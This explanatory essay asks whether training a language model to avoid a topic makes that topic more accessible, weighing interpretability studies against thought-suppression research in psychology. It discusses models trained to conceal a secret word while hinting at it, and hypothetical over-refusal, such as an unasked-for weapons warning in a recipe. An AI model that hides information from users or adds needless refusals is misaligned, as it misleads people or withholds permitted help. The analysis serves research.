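# Does training a model to avoid a topic make the topic more accessible to it?

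## What would it mean for a forbidden topic to become more accessible to a model?

The companies that build large language models, the programs behind most chatbots, train them to refuse or sidestep certain topics, such as how to make weapons. Some people suspect that this training backfires. Suppose a user asks for a lamb stew recipe, and the model gives one but adds that it cannot help anyone use a kitchen knife as a weapon, though the user never mentioned weapons. These people would say that the training has kept the topic active inside the model, so it now comes up where it does not belong.

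The idea comes from psychology, where many people take the white bear experiments to show that suppressing a thought brings it back, and researchers have since applied it to language models. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) argues that a model told not to reveal an answer probably has to maintain a representation of that answer to check each new word against it, and that this checking pulls the whole text towards the answer. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) describes an opposing effect in GPT-2 Small, an early model, which has a component that lowers the probability of forbidden words. Both papers concern instructions in a prompt, whereas the suspicion about the stew concerns training. Understanding why that difference matters requires a rough picture of how a model works.

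### How a model produces text, and how training changes it

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the program picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. For each token in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers called activations. Each of the model's layers in turn uses this list to compute changes and adds them to it, and the model computes the probabilities from the final version. The model computes the activations afresh for each text. Training sets the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the model's parts, and they stay the same whatever the user types.

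A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space can stand for a concept. The further the point lies along the direction, the more active the concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, finds such a direction by recording the activations just before the model answers a request to talk about the concept and subtracting their average over 100 other concepts. Other researchers have found directions for harm and for refusal.

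A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a concept from the activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, use the standard form

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers fitted on examples with and without the concept, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A high *p* means that information about the concept is there to read. It does not mean that the model uses the information, a limit that Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge for their own probes.

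Developers first train a model to predict text. They feed it billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights when it predicts badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. A base model only continues text, so given a question about bombs, it may write an answer or five more questions. Developers teach the model to refuse later, and they have three main ways of doing so.

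In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the answers they want and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. For safety, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes, they pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with ordinary answers, and a number between 0 and 1 sets how much the refusals count in training.

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, this contrast teaches the model which categories of request warrant refusal. The developer also found that refusals written by people inflated the refusal rate, while refusals the model generated itself did not.

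In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, a scoring system rewards or penalises it, and the weights shift towards answers that scored well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as canonical a pipeline in which the scorer is itself a model fitted to preference data, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Some developers use fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in turn, as was done for the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). An aligned model is one that has come out of this further training helpful and disposed to refuse harmful requests.

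Any of these methods can serve as avoidance training, which here means changing a model's weights so that it refuses, deflects or does not mention a topic. A suppression instruction is a sentence in the prompt, such as "do not mention weapons". It leaves the weights unchanged and works only through the activations, and only while it remains in the text. If training caused the remark in the stew recipe, the prompt need not have contained such an instruction. But a company that runs a chatbot often places its own instructions ahead of the user's message, so someone who sees a stray remark about weapons cannot tell from the remark alone whether training or an instruction produced it.

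### Four measures of accessibility

Accessibility, for present purposes, is how readily a concept becomes active or gets used. That is still loose, since at least four different measurements could go by the name:

- The concept is decodable, which is to say that a probe can read it from the activations.
- The concept is strongly active: the activations lie far along its direction.
- A weak or ambiguous cue is enough to trigger it. A model might take a question about how to kill a frozen program for a question about violence. Treating a harmless request as if it were about a forbidden topic is a false alarm, also called over-refusal.
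- The concept is likely to appear in the output. The remark about knives as weapons is a spurious mention, a reference to a topic that nothing in the request calls for.

A model can score high on one of these measures and at the bottom of another. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of a small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, to play a guessing game in which each version gave hints about its own secret word but never said it. When asked directly for the word, none of the versions gave it in ten attempts, so the word was inaccessible by the output measure. To measure activity, the researchers read the activations at layer 32 as if they were the final ones and listed the five words with the highest average probability. The secret word made the list on at least one of ten prompts for 75% of the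 versions, but on only 35% of all prompts, so the method often misses it.

In the same models, the result depends heavily on the cue. When the researchers started the model's reply with a phrase like "My secret word is", 15% of the versions completed it correctly at least once. After three turns of the game, 70% did. The output measure also depends on which words one counts. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared the next-word scores of such a model with those of the original. When the secret word was "smile", the words that stood out included "selfies" and "photographs". If one counted only "smile", the model would appear to avoid the topic perfectly.

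A topic can also be decodable without being active, at least if activity is measured by the words that the activations dispose the model to say. In *Verbalizable Representations*, a past-tense sentence moved a probe for tense by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the list of words the model was disposed to produce. In a separate experiment, Claude continued a passage correctly in the past tense although "past" never appeared in that list. So a report that a topic is "still in there" is not very informative unless we know which measurement it is based on.

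### Three claims in one suspicion

The story about the stew needs all of the following to be true:

1. Avoidance training strengthens the concept of weapons inside the model.
2. The strengthened concept is then active on requests that have nothing to do with weapons.
3. That activity makes the model mention weapons.

Each can fail while the others hold. Training might strengthen the concept only in text that really is about weapons, which is roughly what a developer would want from a good detector, and leave recipes unaffected. There is some reason to expect wider effects, though. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, states that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Its example is a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, which might generalise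 to being the kind of entity that puts covering itself ahead of the user's needs. That would be a change in the model's general character, in which the concept of weapons plays no special part. A model that had become defensive in this way might warn about weapons, allergies and hot oil alike. Alternatively, the people who compared answers may have liked safety caveats, and the model learned to add them. In either case the spurious mention would be real, but suppression would not explain it.

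A topic can be active inside a model without the model being about to mention it. In the guessing-game models, a concept was active but unsaid. *Verbalizable Representations* suggests that activity can even help a model stay silent. The researchers gave Claude sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked it to name a country that the sentence did not describe. When they deleted the direction for France from the earlier layers in the range they studied, the model wrongly answered "France" about five times as often, though it could still name France about as well when asked to. Deleting another country's direction had a much smaller effect. The test covered 63 items and relied on an instruction in the prompt, so the result may not carry over to avoidance training.

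### The comparison problem

"More accessible" is a comparison, and the obvious baseline, a model that never saw the topic mentioned, is the wrong one. The sentence "do not mention weapons" contains the word "weapons", so any model that reads it will have weapons among its activations, just as it would after reading that a museum has weapons on display. Finding that the concept is more active than in the baseline model would show only that models process the words in their prompts.

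In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude copied out an unrelated sentence while the prompt said something about a target concept, and the researchers checked whether the concept ranked first in their readout of the activations. With no instruction about the concept, it almost never did. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant raised the rate above that baseline, which the paper likens to the white bear effect. An appendix adds a condition in which the prompt merely names the concept. On two of the three kinds of task, that alone put the concept first on most trials. Forbidding the thought left it at about the same rate, and calling it irrelevant brought it well below. The ban therefore looks like a backfire when compared with no mention of the concept, but not when compared with a bare mention, which is the comparison that isolates suppression. Anthropic's *A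 global workspace in language models* (2026), the summary for general readers, draws the white bear parallel after comparing the forbidden concept only with one the model is told to think about and one that never comes up.

Ramnauth and Scassellati found the same pattern with probes. At one early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average probe score was 0.07 when the concept was absent, 0.88 when the prompt forbade it and 0.87 when the prompt asked for it. Their comparison is also flawed, because the prompt that mentions the concept without forbidding it tells the model to include it in the answer, which mixes exposure to the concept with a request to use it.

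Training a model to refuse a topic also exposes it to that topic, since every example of a refused weapons question contains a weapons question. If weapons are more active in the model afterwards, repeated exposure might fully explain the change. A fair test needs a second model, trained by the same method on the same questions the same number of times, but with ordinary answers in place of refusals. The test could use a harmless topic such as cheese, to avoid training a model to answer weapons questions. The two models' exposure would still differ, because an answer about cheese mentions cheese more than a refusal does. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) is an example of the careful matching needed. It trained the same base models by three methods on matched data, with 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety collection. However, all three methods were meant to teach safe behaviour,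 so the design can separate the effects of the methods but not the effect of refusal from that of exposure.

The guessing-game models don't avoid this problem, even though the secret word never occurred in their training data, because they were also trained to give hints about it. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ran the original model on the same transcripts and looked for regions of the activations that only the trained model occupied. In 17 of 21 models, at least one such region had the hidden word among its four closest matches, so training did put the word there. But a model can hardly hint at "gold" without representing it, so the hint training may explain this result. The comparison lacks a control model that learned to give the same hints but was free to say the word.

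To show that avoidance training strengthens a concept, researchers would compare the refusing model with a model that had equal exposure to the topic but wasn't trained to refuse it, using texts about the topic and weak cues for it. To show that the concept is active in unrelated contexts, they would compare the two models on texts such as recipes. They would also add a third model trained to refuse a different topic, in case any avoidance training makes a model generally oversensitive. Ramnauth and Scassellati used a prompt-based version of this control when they forbade flowers and looked for white bears.

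A difference between the twins in the rate of spurious mentions would be some evidence that activity causes mentions, but researchers would also have to delete the concept's direction and see whether the mentions stop. They would also need a background rate, since some topics come up even when the prompt doesn't refer to them. When Ramnauth and Scassellati tested Llama-3.1-8B with no reference to the target concept in the prompt, it still named the concept in 10% of its answers.

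## Do people think more about a thought after trying to suppress it?

Psychologists distinguish two ways that suppressing a thought can backfire. Immediate enhancement means thinking of something more often while trying to suppress it. The rebound effect means thinking of it more often after a period of suppression than people who never suppressed it. The evidence for the two effects is quite different, and for both, as with language models, the results depend heavily on the choice of comparison.

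In nearly all of these experiments, people suppress a thought for a few minutes because a researcher has just asked them to. That is closer to telling a model in its prompt to suppress a topic than to training it to avoid one, so even a solid effect in people would not settle whether avoidance training makes a topic more accessible to a model.

### The white bear experiments

Dostoevsky dared his readers not to think of a polar bear and predicted that it would come to mind every minute. According to Scientific American's *Of polar bears and consciousness*, the psychologist Daniel Wegner read this and decided to test it. For the first experiment in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) had 34 students sit alone with a tape recorder and say whatever went through their minds. After a practice period, half of them spent five minutes trying not to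 think of a white bear and then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. Everyone rang a bell whenever the bear came to mind, and the researchers counted the rings and the spoken mentions, counting a mention with a ring only once.

The students who began with suppression still registered the bear 6.3 times in five minutes on average, close to what Dostoevsky had predicted. When they then thought of the bear on purpose, they registered it about 22 times, against about 16 for the students who had started with that task. This difference is the original rebound effect, and it was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. Bell rings also became more frequent as the minutes passed in the period after suppression, while in every other period they became less frequent.

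The rebound appeared when the students were trying to think of a white bear, a detail that retellings tend to leave out. The experiment shows that earlier suppression made them think of bears more when invited to, which is a weaker result than the thought returning uninvited. The design also compares one group's second five minutes with the other group's first. Tiredness should lower a later count, which would make the rebound more impressive, but practice at reporting thoughts might raise it. For that reason, Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, advise caution about rebounds from designs of this kind.

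On the tapes, the thought of the bear almost always returned during suppression when a student had finished a sentence or a thought and fallen silent. Wegner and his co-authors concluded that people suppress a thought by distracting themselves with whatever is at hand, such as the light switch. People soon lose interest in the distraction and ask themselves what they were supposed to be doing, which reminds them of the white bear. They have also looked at the light switch, the room and the experimenter as things that are not white bears, so each becomes loosely associated with the bear and can later serve as a reminder. Wegner and his co-authors called this negative cuing.

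If negative cuing is right, people who use a single distractor should end up with fewer reminders of the suppressed thought. The second experiment tested this on 49 students. It repeated the two original conditions and added a third, in which students began with suppression but were told to try to think of a red Volkswagen if a white bear came to mind. In the later period of deliberate thinking, the ordinary suppressors registered thoughts of the bear about 34 times, the Volkswagen group 21 times, and the students who had started by thinking of the bear about 15 times. The Volkswagen instruction therefore removed most of the rebound, although it did not reliably reduce bear thoughts during suppression.

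Other results from the same experiment fit less well. During their suppression periods, the ordinary suppressors also registered more bear thoughts than the students who suppressed second, which had not happened the first time. The paper acknowledges that they may simply have been quicker to report a thought. The time that students spent talking about the bear did not have this problem, and on that measure the rebound was 116 seconds against 65, just short of statistical significance. Within the Volkswagen group, students who mentioned the car more often tended to think of the bear slightly more afterwards, not less, though with 17 students this could easily be chance.

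### A search and a monitor

Wegner later put forward a more general account in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). It proposes that any attempt to control one's mind sets two processes going. Applied to the white bear, it works like this:

1. A person decides not to think of a white bear.
2. An operating process searches for other things to think about. This takes effort and attention.
3. A monitoring process checks whether the search is still needed, by scanning for any sign of the bear. It runs without effort and outside awareness.
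4. To recognise a bear, the monitor has to be sensitive to bears, so the thought stays close to the surface. This does little harm while the search keeps the mind full of other things.
5. A second demand on attention, such as having to remember a number, weakens the search but leaves the monitor running. Psychologists call such a demand cognitive load. Bear thoughts now get through more easily, which produces immediate enhancement.
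6. When the person stops trying, the search ends but the sensitivity remains, which produces the rebound.

Accounts of the theory differ on what causes the rebound. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, attributes it to the monitor, as above, while Wang and colleagues attribute it mainly to the reminders from the 1987 paper and use the monitor to explain what happens during suppression. Neither account implies that suppression usually fails. Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing for Any Occasion*, holds that the monitor helps people avoid the worst thing in most situations and makes errors more likely only under stress, time pressure or distraction.

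People have applied step 4 to language models, arguing that a model told to hide an answer has to keep checking for it. But this kind of monitoring is part of an ongoing effort to avoid a thought. The theory doesn't cover a mind that learned earlier to respond to a topic in a certain way but isn't currently trying to avoid it.

### Hyperaccessible words

The main early evidence for step 5 comes from two experiments by Wegner and Ralph Erber in *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts* (1992). In the first, people gave word associations to prompts while trying either to suppress a word, such as "house", or to concentrate on it. When they had to answer quickly, people who were suppressing "house" said it in response to a related prompt, such as "home", more often than people who were concentrating on it.

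The second experiment used colour naming. People generally take longer to name the colour of a printed word if the word catches their attention. Participants took longer to name the colour of a word they were suppressing when they also had to remember a number. With a number to remember, they also took longer than people who were concentrating on the word. Wegner and Erber called the suppressed word hyperaccessible because it seemed to come to mind more readily than a word people were deliberately thinking about. Wang and colleagues put the differences in the two experiments at 0.54 and 0.76 standard deviations, from samples of 56 and 23 people.

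A thought can be accessible, in the sense that a weak cue easily triggers it, even when people don't report having it. Wegner and Smart describe a state they call deep cognitive activation, in which a person has managed to stop thinking of something and no longer reports it, but subtle tests indicate that it still interferes with other thoughts.

On Wegner's theory, however, people who try to think of a house also have a monitor, which scans for anything that is not a house. Under load, their efforts should fail too, and their minds should wander. Wang and colleagues accept that this wandering accounts for part of the gap between suppressors, who think of the target more, and concentrators, who think of it less. So the word-association result does not show that suppression made "house" more accessible than it would be for someone who had merely heard the word. The colour-naming result is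 somewhat stronger evidence, because suppressed words interfered more under load than without it, and wandering concentrators cannot explain that.

### Rival explanations of the rebound

Wegner proposed both negative cuing and the monitor, but the two make different predictions. If the light switch and the room have become reminders, moving somewhere else after suppressing a thought should shrink the rebound, because the person leaves the reminders behind. The 1987 paper makes this prediction and suggests that this may be why travel sometimes relieves old worries. A monitor would go with the person, so moving should not shrink the rebound. Negative cuing also predicted in advance that thinking of a Volkswagen would reduce the rebound, whereas it is hard to see why that would make a monitor less sensitive afterwards.

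Another explanation is reactance, the tendency to resist an order. On this account, a ban on thinking about white bears makes the thought attractive, and people indulge it when the ban ends. But an order to think of white bears should also provoke resistance, so students who began with that order should have been especially good at suppressing the thought later. Instead, they registered it 7.3 times during suppression in the first experiment, against 6.3 for the students who suppressed first. Reactance also implies that people who choose to suppress a thought should have no rebound, since nobody ordered them to. Wang and colleagues note that suppression in daily life is mostly voluntary, and that laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate ironic effects.

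Jens Förster and Nira Liberman proposed that people notice the bear keeps coming back despite their efforts, infer that they must want to think about it, and do so once they are free to. On this view, the rebound should be larger in people who notice more failures, and it should shrink if they can blame the failures on something else, such as the difficulty of the task. Wegner's group had considered and rejected a similar idea in 1987. Among the students who suppressed first, the number of failures during suppression had almost no relation to the number of bear thoughts afterwards (a correlation of −0.10). Among those who started by thinking of the bear, the two counts were positively correlated (0.55). But with 17 students in each group, these correlations are very rough estimates. Niczyporuk also thinks the inference account explains some later findings better than the monitor does.

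Which of these explanations is right matters for the comparison with language models. A model might contain something like a monitor, or something like a learned link between a topic and its surroundings. It would be much more surprising to find a model resenting an order or drawing conclusions about its own desires. Niczyporuk doubts that any single theory covers all the results from people, largely because the results are so inconsistent. That inconsistency also raises the question of whether there is a rebound to explain at all.

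### The replication record

Niczyporuk reports that three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, all found a small to medium rebound (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001; Magee, Harden and Teachman, 2012; Wang and colleagues, 2020). But the difference was in the opposite direction in 18% of the cases in the 2001 analysis and 46% of those in the 2020 analysis.

Wang and colleagues gathered 31 studies from 1987 to 2015, which gave 83 comparisons. They expressed each result as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive *d* means the target thought was more frequent or more accessible in suppressors than in people who had concentrated on it. A few studies instead compared suppressors with the same people before they began to suppress the thought.

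| When the thought was measured | Comparisons | People | Average *d* (95% confidence interval) | *d* corrected for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | 1,537 | −1.38 (−1.84 to −0.93) | −0.53 |
| During suppression, under load | 7 | 355 | 0.34 (0.07 to 0.61) | 0.52 |
| After suppression | 41 | 1,636 | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.35) | −0.07 |

A rebound of 0.19 is small. It would put the average person who suppressed the thought at about the 58th percentile of the comparison group. The 1987 study found an effect three times as large, 0.57.

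The last column deals with the possibility that journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones. Small studies vary more by chance, so if only the striking ones reach print, small studies will show larger effects than large studies do. The correction fits a line through the results,

*d* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · *s*²,

where *s* is the standard error of each result, which is large for small studies. The value of *b*₀ is then an estimate of what a perfectly precise study would find. For the rebound it came to −0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A variant that uses *s* in place of *s*² gave −0.18, a significant effect in the opposite direction, although the rule that Wang and colleagues followed favours the first formula here.

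They also warn that corrections of this kind become unreliable when results differ between studies for reasons other than chance, and they estimate that such differences account for 72% of the variation among the rebound results. So the correction cannot prove that there is no rebound. They still conclude that people generally think about a thought more after suppressing it, but they call for large preregistered replications in several laboratories.

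The individual results in the appendix give more reason for doubt. The four largest samples tested for a rebound, with 87 to 144 people each, all show a slight reversal, between −0.12 and −0.19. Three of the four compared people with their own earlier baseline, so tiredness may have lowered the later counts. The eight comparisons from unpublished theses have a simple average of −0.09, against 0.25 for the 33 published ones. Half of the eight involved people with symptoms of conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder, which may explain some of the difference, but it is also what one would expect if journals preferred to publish rebounds.

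Wang and colleagues left out eight eligible studies because they could not obtain the numbers they needed. One was a 1998 dissertation called *Nonreplicating white bears and other irrepressible cautions*, and two came from Wegner and his collaborators, so the omissions may not all favour one side.

Niczyporuk (December 2025) argues that the rebound has not been replicated enough and that publication bias is likely, and concludes that nobody has convincingly demonstrated paradoxical effects of suppression in healthy people. Given these numbers, that is the safer conclusion. A small rebound may exist under some conditions, but the popular claim that suppressing a thought reliably brings it back stronger goes well beyond the data.

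In the first row of the table, suppressors report far fewer thoughts of a bear, but that is to be expected because they are mostly compared with people who are trying to think of one. Niczyporuk describes a fairer design, in which the control group may think about anything but must also signal every thought of a white bear. Those people have heard the bear mentioned and have a reason to watch for it, so they are the human counterpart of a model whose prompt names a concept without forbidding it. Suppressors usually report fewer target thoughts than this group too, at least when nothing else occupies them. The suspicion about models draws nearly the opposite conclusion from psychology.

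### What the experiments measure

Most of these results depend on people noticing and reporting their own thoughts. Niczyporuk points out that participants may disagree about what counts as having the thought. Someone who pictures the bear's teeth, or briefly remembers the instruction, may or may not ring the bell. People may also under-report the thought to appear obedient, which would make suppression look more successful than it is.

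Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, criticize how the original experiment was run. "Try not to think" could mean blocking out all thoughts, thinking of a pink elephant, repeating a tune in one's head or planning dinner, and these strategies differ in effort and in how well they work. The original researchers did not check whether people kept up the effort. Asking students to ring the bell "every time" the bear came to mind also implied that it would. These faults would distort the results in different directions, since under-reporting would hide an immediate enhancement, while an expectation of failure could create one.

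Defenders of Wegner's theory can answer that the effects also appear in measures that do not rely on introspection, such as colour naming. Such measures may even reveal effects that don't show up in self-reports. Of the seven comparisons made under load, all five that used indirect measures showed enhancement. Two of these were by Slepian, Oikawa and Smyth (2014), whose participants suppressed thoughts of being evaluated while memorising a string of numbers. The two comparisons that used self-reports showed the reverse. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the type of measure matters as well as the load.

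Only one comparison in their list used an indirect measure during suppression without any load. It was a 1991 experiment by Merckelbach and colleagues with 29 people, and it found a large enhancement of 0.99. Every indirect measure taken during suppression therefore showed enhancement, with or without load, a pattern they do not discuss. The apparent effect of load could partly reflect how researchers measured the thought. Six small comparisons cannot settle this, but the pattern weakens the claim that load is what makes suppression backfire.

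Suppression may make a thought both less frequent and more easily triggered. In 2010, Giuliano and Wicha used both self-reports and brain recordings to study suppression in 20 people. By self-report, suppression worked very well (−1.57), but they interpreted the participants' brain responses as evidence that the suppressed meaning was still active. The guessing-game models that kept a secret word active without saying it showed a similar pattern. Niczyporuk is more sceptical, because studies that use indirect measures often do not check them against self-reports, and those that do check do not consistently find the expected relationship. A slow response to a coloured word, for example, might reflect the thought's accessibility or the strain of doing several things at once.

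Mamat and colleagues raise a version of this last objection. Adding a load typically makes people switch between tasks. In the word-association experiment, they had to suppress a word, take in a prompt and produce an association. Switching away from a task tends to inhibit it, and people perform worse just after returning to it. On this account, the suppressed word comes to mind because the other tasks keep interrupting the suppression, which explains the failure without a monitor. They suggest that a load without switching might not cause this failure.

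One study in the meta-analysis is relevant to that suggestion. Cioffi and Holloway (1993) used pain as the load, so participants had no second task to switch to, and the effect during suppression was 0.81. But participants were also suppressing thoughts of the pain itself, so the load and the target were not independent.

A more recent attempt to avoid self-reports gave mixed results. In *No sound is more distracting than the one you're trying not to hear*, Kolbeinsson, Asutay and colleagues (2022) played a steady noise to 60 people who were memorising sequences of seven letters. Half were told to shut the noise out with all their power. Everyone then searched for a symbol on a screen while the same noise played. The suppressors responded faster, which the researchers had predicted as a sign of heightened vigilance, but did not rate the noise as louder or more unpleasant.

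In a second experiment, with an unpleasant noise resembling tinnitus, the suppressors made more errors in the visual search when the noise was present, and this time they rated it as louder. The researchers regard this as preliminary support for a rebound that depends on how unpleasant the sound is. But the effect was on speed in the first experiment and on errors in the second, and with several outcomes in each, some differences are likely to appear by chance. The suppressors also read a paragraph about the noise before they began, while the control group's instructions never mentioned it. Drawing the suppressors' attention to the noise might have been enough to produce the differences.

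### Longer suppression

Almost all of this research covers very short periods. Wang and colleagues note that nobody knows how long a rebound lasts beyond the first ten minutes, and that no study of load had run longer than ten minutes or repeated the suppression over several sessions. The exception among the studies without load is a 1994 experiment by Trinder and Salkovskis, in which people suppressed their own intrusive thoughts for four days in daily life. Its immediate enhancement, 1.67, was the largest in the collection. Suppression may therefore not always work without load, especially for thoughts that matter to the person, but this was a single study of 32 people who reported their own thoughts.

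Wegner speculated in 1994 that the effortful search might become more automatic over time, so that it needed less attention and distraction disrupted it less. If so, prolonged practice, the closest thing in these experiments to avoidance training, could make suppression more reliable. Memory research partly supports this, since people who repeatedly practise not recalling a word tend to remember it less well afterwards.

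## Can practice at not thinking of something make it harder to recall?

Psychologists study this kind of practice with the think/no-think task, which Anderson and Green (2001) introduced in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control*. Students first learned 40 pairs of unrelated words, such as "ordeal" and "roach", practising until they could supply the second word of at least half the pairs when shown the first.

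In the practice phase, the first words appeared one at a time as cues. For some cues, the students had to say the partner aloud. For others, which they had seen in advance, they had to look at the cue for four seconds without letting the partner enter their minds. If "ordeal" was one of these and a student said "roach", a loud beep followed. About two thirds of the trials required an answer, so answering became a habit that the students had to override. They suppressed some words once and others 8 or 16 times. Another set of pairs did not appear in this phase and served as the baseline.

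Finally, the researchers told the students to ignore the earlier instructions and give the partner of every cue. The students were less likely to recall a word they had suppressed 16 times than a baseline word, and the more often they had suppressed a word, the worse they recalled it, an effect called suppression-induced forgetting. Sixteen suppressions took about a minute in total.

The comparison with the baseline words is fairly demanding, because nothing had reminded the students of those words since the learning phase. They had seen "ordeal" 16 times, which might have been expected to help them remember "roach".

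### A weakened link or a weakened memory

"Ordeal" could stop leading to "roach" in several ways. A student might have spent the four seconds thinking about something else, such as a court case, which then interferes with recall when "ordeal" appears again. The link between the two words might have weakened. Or "roach" itself might have become harder to recall. In the first two cases, the memory of "roach" is intact, and a different cue should still bring it to mind.

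Anderson and Green therefore also tested the students with a new cue, "insect r__". The students again recalled the suppressed words at a rate below baseline, by about the same amount, and the researchers concluded that suppression had inhibited the memory itself. The distinction applies to models too, because if training only weakened the link between familiar phrasings of a request and a forbidden topic, the topic would remain just as accessible from an unfamiliar phrasing.

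Three further experiments tested simpler explanations. Paying students for correct answers and encouraging them to guess made little difference, so they were probably not holding words back. Students were also told that trying not to think about something makes people think about it more, so suppressed words should be easier to remember. Most believed this, but they still recalled the suppressed words less well. In the last experiment, 16 students had to recall the partner silently without saying it, and this caused no forgetting. Leaving a word unsaid was therefore not enough to cause forgetting, and students had to keep it out of mind.

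### The replication record

Other researchers soon had trouble reproducing the effect. In *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues reported no suppression-induced forgetting in three experiments that used the same kind of word pairs and both kinds of cue.

The largest meta-analysis, *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025), nevertheless found evidence of forgetting. It combined 500 effects from 120 studies and estimated the average at between 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations. Forgetting was about 6% with the original cue, 5–6% with a new cue, and 2–4% when people only had to recognise the item. It increased with more repetitions, at least when the test used the original cue. However, results varied widely between studies, and Anderson is one of the paper's ten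 authors.

*Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 25 studies that compared healthy people with people who had a psychological disorder or scored high on a related trait.

| Group | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.28 (0.14 to 0.43) |
| Depression | 0.05 (−0.19 to 0.29) |
| Anxiety, including post-traumatic stress | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) |
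| Mixed conditions | 0.17 (−0.09 to 0.43) |
| Repressive coping style | 0.42 (0.32 to 0.52) |

The analysis detected no forgetting in depressed people, and anxious people recalled suppressed items slightly better than baseline items. The result for anxious people is the closest to a backfire in this literature, but it comes from only five studies with 90 anxious participants. Even for healthy people, a new study's true effect would be expected to fall between −0.38 and 0.95, where positive values mean forgetting, so a competent replication could easily find no effect. Stramaccia and colleagues also warn that publication bias may have inflated the healthy average, and they obtained only three unpublished experiments.

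A preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to their methods and analysis before collecting data, avoids much of that problem. *Suppression-induced forgetting* (Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues, 2023) reports one with 150 people, run over video calls with an experimenter present throughout. Participants learned every pair and then suppressed each of 12 words 12 times. With the original cue, they recalled 78.6% of suppressed words and 79.1% of baseline words (*d* = 0.03). With a new cue, they recalled 72.8% and 73.9% (*d* = 0.06). The data were more probable if suppression had no effect than if it caused forgetting, by a factor of about eight with the original cue and six with the new one.

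Practising recall did affect memory as expected, since participants later remembered 97.8% of the words they had practised recalling. Disobedience doesn't seem to explain the lack of forgetting, because the 63 people who reported following the instructions perfectly showed no clear forgetting either. Wiechert and colleagues acknowledge that the online setting might explain it, but still think their findings call the robustness of the effect into question. With the original cue, their confidence interval (−0.13 to 0.20) excludes the average of 0.28 for healthy people, though it just reaches the bottom of the range that Clark and colleagues give.

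A newer laboratory study, *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later Recall* (Wolsink, Jacob and Merz, 2026), found mixed evidence that suppression reduces recall. Its 80 participants recalled 87% of suppressed words and 89% of baseline words. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.040), but a Bayesian analysis slightly favoured no effect (Bayes factor = 0.89).

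They had suspected that counting words as remembered or forgotten was too crude, since a suppressed word might still come to mind but take longer. Recall time would be a finer measure of accessibility. Suppressed words did not reliably take longer to recall, but the study was too small to rule out a slight delay. More than half of the participants had expected a memory test, which may have weakened their efforts to suppress the words.

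A larger replication across several laboratories could settle much of this. *Controlling unwanted memories* (2021) describes the plan, which includes one version telling people to think of a substitute and another telling them only to avoid the thought. Kevin van Schie was scheduled to present the project at the Association for Psychological Science (APS) convention in Barcelona on 29 May 2026. The APS session listing, *Forgetting By Design* (2026), describes suppression as something that "can be observed" but is sensitive to context, and gives no figures. No results appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

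Niczyporuk judges suppression-induced forgetting to be relatively well replicated, and certainly better replicated than the rebound effect. The comparison seems right, but it is more doubtful that the forgetting effect is well replicated, since one careful replication found no effect and another found a difference of two percentage points. A small effect that depends on good laboratory conditions would fit most of the results. None of the average results for healthy people suggests that practice makes a suppressed word easier to recall.

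It is also unclear whether suppression causes the forgetting. In *Intentional forgetting needs intentional remembering*, 39 people did the standard task and 40 did a version with no words to recall during practice. Only the standard task produced forgetting, which suggests that recalling some words interferes with remembering the others. But a study of 40 people would miss an effect size of 0.3 about half the time, so the lack of forgetting in the modified version is only weak evidence against suppression as the cause.

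Clark and colleagues found that telling people to think of a substitute produced more forgetting than other instructions when the test used the original cue, but less forgetting when it used a new cue. We would expect this if people come to associate the substitute with the original cue, which makes the memory harder to recall from that cue but not from others.

### Three days of practice and a three-month follow-up

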